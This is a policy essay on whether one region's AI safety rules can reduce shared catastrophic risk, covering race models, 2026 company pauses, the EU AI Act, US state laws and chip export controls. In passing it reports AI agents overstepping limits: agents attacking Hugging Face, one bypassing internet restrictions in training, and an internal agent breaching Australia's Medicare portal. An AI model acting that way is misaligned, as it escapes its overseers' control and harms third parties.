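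Roussel and colleagues don't estimate C. They infer from open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. Some of this evidence is out of date, such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which his successor revoked. Polls showing that people are worried also don't measure whether a government would value avoiding a catastrophe three times as much as winning.

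*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a higher risk of catastrophe doesn't deter a race at all. It assumes that waiting doesn't change a state's probability of total loss. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much a state can reduce the danger to itself by holding back. Holding back may achieve a lot if a careful leader can still finish first, but little if a reckless rival is almost certain to build the system anyway.

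### Do safety rules cost speed?

Abiri disputes the assumption in most of these models that safety slows developers down. He argues that well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty, because companies hesitate to act when they don't know what they might be liable for. He compares AI safety rules to environmental standards for cars, which he credits with creating Tesla and BYD. He also cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness.

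The environmental evidence is reasonably good, and the results for French factories in the EU carbon market are consistent with it. But a carbon price mainly raises a factory's costs, while a safety test can delay a developer's sales of its model. A company that could absorb a 2% cost increase might still object to a three-month delay.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) starts from the opposite premise, that developing human-level AI is faster and easier without regard for safety. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, similarly expect responsible development to take more time and money, because a responsible company has to test its systems, study their likely effects on society, and sometimes delay or abandon a product.

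How much a region slows down probably depends on the rule. A duty to report incidents, like the one Australia is considering, requires staff and good records but shouldn't delay a new model for long. A compulsory two-month evaluation could delay release by two months if it begins when the model is finished, or by less if evaluators start during training. A ban on training models above some level of capability stops that work altogether.

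Some safety methods also require little sacrifice. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding artificial examples to a model's training data so that it starts with better tendencies. The researchers report only a marginal effect on general capabilities and didn't need a new training method. They call the sacrifice that safety methods usually require a "safety tax", and argue that developers are more likely to adopt methods with a low one. A law that required only such methods would be unlikely to make anyone lose the lead, although it might not prevent the worst accidents.

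Abiri also argues that a lead isn't worth much because it doesn't last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He thinks it makes little sense to give up safety permanently for an advantage that disappears in months. This is a good objection to deregulating for the sake of a lasting lead. But it doesn't show that regulation is harmless, since a small gap also makes it easier for a rival to overtake during a delay.

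### How long can restraint hold?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. If a developer withheld a dangerous ability from the public, people might be able to download a model with a similar ability about four months later.

The four-month lag isn't the same as America's lead over China, because developers in both countries have both open-weight and closed models. It also measures how closely others follow a leader that keeps advancing. If the leader slowed down, followers might too, because they can learn from its products or train their own models on its outputs. The lag therefore probably underestimates how much time a pause by the leader would gain.

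Withholding a model also delays some people more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long different groups take to find a substitute for a withheld model. Well-funded attackers might steal the model, copy its abilities through a paid service or use a foreign alternative, while the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software often can't do any of these.

In his illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43. After one year, 61% of the attackers but only 50% of the defenders would have one. Withholding the model therefore gives these attackers an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. But the calculation doesn't show that publishing the model is better. Less skilled attackers have few substitutes, so withholding could keep almost all of the new ability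 away from them, and publication can't be undone.

The baseline times are assumptions, and they seem long compared with Epoch AI's figure. If the average wait were four months, then by the same formula 95% of people would have a substitute within a year.

A few months could still be enough to prepare. A developer can give selected defenders early access to its model so they can find and fix security holes. Suppose defenders need three months on average, the public release comes after four months, and attackers find substitutes for the model at Commey's baseline rate. A defender would then have about a 65% chance of finishing before the public release and before attackers found a substitute. An uncoordinated delay can therefore be useful even if every rival eventually catches up, provided that someone uses the time to prepare.

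### Building a lead in order to spend it

Some people argue that the need for time is a reason to race. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could "cash in" part of it later, when safety work mattered most. The break-even table supports part of this argument, since a developer with a longer lead has more room for caution. Askell and colleagues note that a front-runner has less incentive to trade safety for speed when the second-placed company is further behind.

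Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work. It relies on the American government wanting to use its lead for safety work, and they argue that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals its developers intended. China might also respond to a growing American lead by speeding up, or even attacking first. A country that races to gain six months for safety work could therefore end up with a more reckless rival and no extra time.

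They also question whether China is racing to superintelligence at all. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and think that American companies with an interest in avoiding regulation have promoted the idea. But Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's ambitions aren't necessarily its government's, though Chinese officials would have good reasons not to advertise a secret programme.

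If China isn't racing, the United States is less likely to lose its lead by passing a safety law. The law might even reduce the risk from China by making Chinese officials less afraid of falling behind. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China could start racing because Americans insist that it already is.

### What companies did in 2026

AI companies have faced similar choices. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it said it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly, taking only as much care as its lead allows.

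Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some of their work later that year. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

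OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes a broad halt to training and testing OpenAI's most capable models with tools. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

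Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down so that safety research and institutions can catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. This is a small example of one developer following another without an agreement, but the pledge was about evaluators, and neither company promised to slow down if the other did.

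There is no clear public evidence that rivals slowed down because OpenAI or Anthropic had paused. Meta also delayed a model, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed the delay to Meta's own safety and security concerns and suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause. This isn't evidence that Anthropic took advantage of the pause, since it must have been preparing the model for much longer than two days.

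*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which takes Amodei's essay as its starting point, models when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention. In one hopeful pattern it studies, the company behind always races, while the leader moves a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up, whichever comes first. Under other assumptions about risk and how much the companies value the future, both race forever.

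The 2026 pauses are weak evidence about what states would do. OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly repairing faults in their own systems, which a company might do even if it cared only about its customers and its legal position. The pauses also lasted weeks, whereas a safety law could slow developers for years. A rival that expects a short pause has little time to respond, so its behaviour doesn't show how it would respond to a long one.

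In one respect, states should find restraint easier than companies do, because OpenAI can't stop Google from continuing, but the American government could slow both at once. But a government may fear losing a war, which is a stronger reason to keep going than the fear of losing customers. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump from September 2026, the month of Amodei's essay: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

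## Can one region's laws change how AI is built elsewhere?

Rivals can cancel part of what a region's law achieves, but the law can also reduce risk outside the region. When the EU required a USB-C port on phones, Apple switched to it worldwide, an example that Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold use in their work on AI regulation. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this kind of influence the Brussels effect in 2012. It is de facto when companies follow EU rules in other markets because one product is cheaper to make than two, and de jure when other governments copy the rules. Both add to S, the reduction in risk outside the region.

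With shared risks, influencing how AI is built abroad may be most of what the EU can hope for, because keeping a dangerous model out of Europe doesn't stop attackers elsewhere from using it against Europeans.

### Stay, split or leave

Bradford argues that a rule spreads when five conditions hold. The market must be too large to abandon, the regulator must be able to write and enforce good rules, and those rules must be stricter than the rules elsewhere. The regulated activity must also be hard to move away, and making a separate version for the region must be expensive. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, turn similar conditions into two decisions for a company: whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to sell the EU version everywhere.

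Suppose a developer makes €100 million a year from a model in the EU and €300 million elsewhere. The table shows its profit, in millions of euros, under three invented rules.

| EU rule | Cost of complying | Cost of a second version | Loss elsewhere if it uses the EU version | Profit if it leaves | Profit with two versions | Profit with one version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label on every chatbot | 2 | 1 | 5 | 300 | **397** | 393 |
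| Safety work during training | 20 | 60 | 10 | 300 | 320 | **370** |
| Very expensive limits on training data | 120 | 60 | 10 | **300** | 220 | 270 |

If Europe requires a label on AI products, a developer shows it only there, because switching it off elsewhere costs almost nothing. If Europe requires safety work during training, the developer does it for everyone, since a separate version would mean training a second model. If a rule costs more than the European market is worth, the developer leaves. Rules about how a company trains a model therefore have the best chance of spreading, as long as they aren't so expensive that the company gives up the market.

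### The 2022 forecast

When the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected parts of it to have a de facto effect, mainly among large American companies selling what the Act calls "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. They thought rules on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity would spread best, and that bans would spread poorly because a company can withdraw a banned product from Europe alone. They also thought a de facto effect was possible for general-purpose models, although the proposal contained no specific duties for them at the time.

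They described four routes to a de jure effect. A government might copy a rule because it seems good, or because the EU promotes it in international bodies. Companies that already comply might lobby for the same rule at home, so that local competitors face the same costs. The EU might also make similar rules a condition of trade. They expected the most copying from smaller countries with close trade ties to the EU, and much less from the American federal government.

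The EU has postponed the rules central to this forecast, so much of it is still untested. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The evidence so far comes mainly from the duties on general-purpose models, which legislators added later.

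### Governments with developers and governments with customers

A government that hosts an AI developer can regulate how the company trains its models and uses them internally, while a government whose residents are only customers can mainly decide what the company may sell them. This matters for accidents because the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal one that OpenAI wasn't selling. California and China host frontier developers. The EU hosts Mistral, in France, but no European company has recently set a record on Epoch AI's capability index.

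In June 2026 Anthropic shut off all access to its most advanced models because it couldn't reliably comply with an American restriction on foreign nationals, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Customers in Europe lost the models because of a decision made in Washington. EU institutions also had to wait for access, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

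### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also report serious incidents, and must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

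These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict market access and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of $30 billion could owe $900 million.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed training summaries, and another asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).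 Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their incidents.

Some lawyers think the Act covers only models that are on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the Act doesn't apply during testing, but does if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. On that reading, the Commission could punish an escape but couldn't set rules for the test that led to it.

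The AI Office also has limited means of checking what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). According to an open letter that Uuk summarises, the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns and requires companies to send the state regular summaries of the risks from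 using their models internally.

SB 53 therefore covers internal use more clearly than the EU's law does. But it probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, because a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Companies also write their own frameworks, so a company can comply by setting low standards and meeting them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below the EU's.

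New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315. Another Californian bill, SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed instead that state-approved private organisations certify developers, who would get some protection from lawsuits in return.

### China

China's rules for its own developers mostly concern what the public sees. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to people in China have had to control its content, and labelling rules for AI-generated material followed in September 2025. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) notes that compliance depends heavily on how officials interpret the rules, which creates a risk of selective enforcement.

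China's 2023 measures exempt research and internal use that doesn't serve the Chinese public. China could regulate training directly, but these measures regulate services, much as a government with AI customers but no developers would. They can still affect people abroad if a company trains a model to avoid forbidden subjects and then publishes its weights, since anyone who downloads the model gets one that avoids those subjects. This is a kind of Beijing effect, though it does nothing to prevent a catastrophic accident.

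### Washington and the states

American states can regulate AI development only as long as Congress lets them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against an earlier proposal to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

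None of these efforts had produced a statute by the end of November 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The most serious attempt in Congress came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In exchange, it would have required large developers to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months.

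That draft is also good evidence that California's law, SB 53, has spread. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, required a "frontier AI framework", and defined a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses the same phrase and the same numbers. Siegmann and Anderljung had suggested that Californian AI rules might influence federal ones.

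Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Trahan is now reworking a later version, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Replacing SB 53 with a federal law needn't increase global risk, since both would cover the same companies. The risk would increase if the federal rules were weaker, or if they became outdated while states couldn't act. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to the three-year freeze on these grounds, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" at a December panel covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

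### Who signed the EU's code

The EU published a voluntary code of practice that shows developers how to comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

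This result is better for catastrophic risks than it may look, because the three companies with the most capable models all signed, and the company that signed only in part accepted the chapter that matters most for those risks.

It is much less clear that signing the code changed what the companies do. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had one before the code existed, and applied it to their models regardless of where the customers were. The Brussels effect predicts a single framework for all markets, but these companies had adopted theirs before the EU required anything. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, even though it had signed the code.

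The EU may have gained earlier warnings. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission about their July incidents before making them public. By contrast, OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it. These were different incidents, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a company facing large European fines has a good reason to notify the Commission first.

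### What companies kept out of Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report by the British research centre GovAI, examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The report has not been formally peer reviewed. At least 11% of the releases were late or missing in the EU compared with the United States, and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases of delay or non-release, according to tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?*.

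The main obstacle was data protection law. Figueiredo (2026) reports that the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, though they warned that enforcing it might cause them. Their data end before enforcement began.

Companies have continued to withhold products since then. In September 2026 Apple launched a new AI version of Siri but didn't offer it on phones in the EU or China, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. Apple didn't explain exactly why, and the article points to a wider dispute over how closed its systems are.

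In these cases, companies treated Europe separately instead of changing the product for everyone. This may protect Europeans better against local harms, such as misuse of their personal data, but attackers elsewhere can use a model while its European release is delayed. The web version of Claude 3 Opus, for example, reached the EU 71 days late. However, nearly nine in ten releases reached the EU without a recorded delay. The companies evidently want to stay in the market, which gives the EU some influence over them.

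### Which countries copied the Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to the EU's law. It requires risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" systems, which resemble the EU's high-risk category. Argentina, Brazil and Canada also introduced broad AI bills, according to Fritz and Giardini, who track digital regulation. Canada's bill lapsed in 2025. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes how Britain deliberately chose a different approach. In 2023, Britain's technology secretary presented the freedom to do so as a benefit of leaving the EU.

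Two governments may pass similar laws because they responded to the same problem in the same way, not because one copied the other. Governments can also share a principle but set different requirements, as Fritz and Giardini found when they compared 11 AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph. To make AI fairer, for example, China requires content moderation, while the EU requires human oversight.

Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, concludes that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI". It argues that many countries likely to imitate the EU have turned away from hard regulation, or towards closer relations with the United States or China.

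### The data protection precedent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, is the usual example of what the AI Act might achieve abroad. It influenced laws in California and in China, whose 2021 privacy law gives people similar protection against companies, but not against the state. Siegmann and Anderljung note that some large technology companies began calling for a similar US federal law.

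*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that AI developers around the world still use the GDPR's terminology in their privacy policies. The AI Act had left only "faint traces" there, and Mistral was the only developer to refer to it explicitly. But a privacy policy is unlikely to mention a law about dangerous models, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce the relevant duties.

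Similar wording also doesn't mean equal protection. In 2018, just before the GDPR took effect, Reuters reported that Facebook was moving about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from terms with its Irish company to terms with its American one, which put them beyond the law's reach. Lancieri and colleagues write that technology companies also captured the Irish privacy regulator, which then failed to enforce the GDPR. The AI Office is harder to capture in this way because it supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, so a company can't choose a more lenient national authority.

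The GDPR is a mixed precedent. It changed laws and documents abroad, but it also led AI companies to delay or withhold models in Europe more often than any other law did.

### Four possible worlds

*AI regulation* (Lancieri et al., 2025) treats regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply with the rules or evade them. If companies evade the rules, the government can enforce them more strictly or tolerate the evasion, and a company may eventually leave the market. When many governments play this game at once, there are four possible outcomes. The table's last column adds what each would mean for shared risks.

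| Outcome | What happens | Effect on shared risks |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Countries keep different rules and accept some evasion | Each law reduces only the risk from developers it can reach |
| International harmonisation | Governments align their rules | Large reduction if the common standard is strict |
| Unilateral imposition | Companies follow one strict government's rules everywhere | One law can reduce risk worldwide |
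| Global fragmentation | Companies build separate products or abandon some markets | Dangerous models remain available where rules are weakest |

Lancieri and colleagues consider a Brussels effect unlikely in the short to medium term, because AI is too closely tied to industrial policy and geopolitical competition. They expect "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on their own rules on the issues that matter most to them and cooperate where the benefits are clear. They also worry about regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve companies instead of the public, and think Mistral has partly achieved it in the EU.

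Fragmented regulation harms safety as well as business. Fritz and Giardini point out that a company dealing with an AI incident may have to send different reports to several authorities when it should be limiting the damage. This is a real problem for start-ups, but large companies such as OpenAI can afford the extra lawyers.

The sceptics are probably right about governments, few of which have copied the AI Act. The EU itself has postponed parts of the Act, and the Commission may hesitate to use its powers because President Trump has threatened the EU with "a very big price" for fining Google under another digital law.

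Their case is weaker for companies. The EU doesn't need Brazil or Britain to copy its law if a handful of developers change how they train and test models for everyone. Safety work during training is also expensive to confine to one market. Chatham House is right that the code isn't binding, but the duties behind it are. The Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months by December, so the lack of visible results is weak evidence of what it could achieve. A good test would be whether it ever makes a developer change a model, and whether users outside Europe get the same change.

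### Has anyone moved?

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome "might move development" to countries with fewer rules. This would be regulatory arbitrage, like a cement works leaving the EU's carbon market. But the article gives no example of a developer doing so.

In the departures that others cite, companies didn't move their engineering teams. OpenAI stopped serving China in 2024, and Meta and Apple held back AI products from Europe. Facebook's change of terms was arbitrage, but it only involved contracts. SB 53 hasn't driven OpenAI or Anthropic out of San Francisco either, though that isn't very strong evidence, since complying costs them little and a strict law might have a different effect.

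The EU has less to lose from companies relocating than California does, because its AI Act applies to models sold in Europe wherever their developers work. A company that trains its models in Texas would still have to comply unless it gave up its European customers.

Companies have had more success getting laws changed than avoiding them by moving. France and Germany lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models, according to Chatham House, because they worried about competitiveness. In Colorado, Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI law. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced it with a version that the privacy group EPIC says removed many important safety and testing requirements. The original law dealt mainly with discrimination, a local harm, but a lawsuit or a threat to leave could weaken a law on catastrophic risk in the same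 way. The region's own reduction in risk, D, would then shrink even if no developer moved.

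## Can a country that controls a key input act for the rest?

A developer can avoid the EU's rules by giving up its European customers, but it can't train a frontier model without a very large number of specialised chips. A government that decides who may buy those chips can therefore affect companies that its other laws don't reach. The United States has used this power against Chinese companies since 2022.

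### Who makes the chips

A few companies dominate each step of production, and all of them are in the United States or in places friendly to it.

| Step | Main companies | Closest Chinese substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, Google and AMD (United States) | Huawei |
| Manufacturing them | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT |
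| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands), the only supplier | None yet |

Many steps in the AI supply chain have only 1 to 3 manufacturers, whereas each of the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting countries control has 6 to 59, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

No country controls every step of chip production. The American government can regulate chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan because it claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology. It has less power over Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, so it needed help from those governments.

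### Four years of chip controls

The United States acted alone at first. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. Chinese factories could still have bought comparable equipment from other countries. In 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands, which had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, did the same for some of ASML's older machines. Both governments acted under their own laws, without a treaty, but they had negotiated with Washington first.

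Nvidia responded to the first controls by designing the H800, a chip for China that stayed within the limits. In October 2023 BIS changed how it measured chips and extended its licence requirements to 43 countries to stop resale, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls (Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024)).

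The Trump administration then both tightened and loosened the controls. It restricted another chip made for China, the H20, in April 2025 and relented in July. In January 2026 it began considering sales of the more powerful H200 case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including a cap on sales to China at half the quantity sold to American customers. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, but it is far from obsolete. IFP, an American think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used Hopper chips in December 2025.

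Few H200s reached mainland China, partly because Beijing didn't want them there. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries came in August and that companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. In November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the previous quarter, but on 17 November it said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping them.

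The day before, BIS had closed a large gap in its controls. They covered where a chip went but not who used it, so a company in Shenzhen could legally log in to Nvidia chips in Malaysia (The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026)). Its new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

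The US government has controlled models too. Anthropic shut off its most advanced models in June 2026 because a government letter required a licence before any foreigner, anywhere, could have them (*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026)). The November rule formally removed a general control on model weights that officials had never enforced, but the government can presumably still send such letters.

### How many chips got through

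Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median estimate, these chips would provide about a third of China's total AI computing power.

The researchers estimated the total in two ways. The first starts from chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each sells. The median was about 530,000 for the first method and 700,000 for the second. Both depend heavily on guesses about undetected smuggling. For the first, the researchers thought that between 10% and 80% of smuggling might have been detected.

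Trade records also point to smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate of over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted hardware, or perhaps 1.5 million chips (Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*). Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. They disagree partly about what to compare the chips with. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which is small for Nvidia but very large for China.

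### China's own chips

Huawei's best AI chip in 2026 has about half the processing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia 5.9 million. After adjusting for performance, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

Even that output depends partly on foreign parts. Huawei's leading chip in 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Huawei's processors a year if they made nothing else. This is compatible with the lower forecast, since a processor is of little use for AI without fast enough memory.

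### How much did the controls slow China down?

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Stanford HAI concludes in its 2026 report that the performance gap has "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026)). A small difference in scores can still take months to make up. But Stanford also finds that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas American models have set every record on Epoch AI's index.

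Neither figure measures the effect of the controls, because American developers also have more money and would probably have been ahead anyway. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to know how far behind Chinese developers would have been with unlimited access to chips.

Chip prices give a rough idea of the delay. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times as much as legal ones, according to Epoch AI, so a developer that relied on them would get between half and two-thirds as many for the same money. If its computing power would otherwise double every nine months, as world chip sales have, it would reach any given level five to nine months late. The real delay could be longer if smugglers can't supply enough chips at any price. It could also be much shorter, since Chinese companies have rented chips abroad and learned to need fewer.

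The controls evidently make AI development harder in China, but haven't kept the country far from the frontier. Tencent's president said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The same article describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips.

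### Advantage and safety

BIS says the controls restrict chips that are "critical for military advantage". Reducing the risk of an accident isn't their stated purpose, and they aren't designed for it. They bar Chinese developers from buying Blackwell chips and allow American developers to buy them, whatever safety practices either follows.

The export controls could still reduce the shared risk by giving American developers a longer lead, if they use it to work on safety. But no export rule requires them to, and the pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks.

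A longer lead can also come with more hostility. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. Suppose the controls increase the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also increase enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 50%. If enmity had stayed at 0.5, the risk would have fallen to 20%.

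The controls have clearly caused friction, though it can't be measured precisely. In November China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). But the friction hasn't ended cooperation. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the new rule came out, and the Chinese account of the meeting includes a promise of more cooperation on AI.

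Another objection, which Jensen Huang raised as Nvidia's chief executive, is that controls push China to replace American chips sooner. The Korea Times reports that Huawei has brought its next AI chip forward by nine months, to early 2027. But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and Beijing limited imports of the H200 even after Washington had approved sales. Selling China more chips now might not slow its search for substitutes much, although the controls may be one reason it is so determined.

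### Two earlier cases

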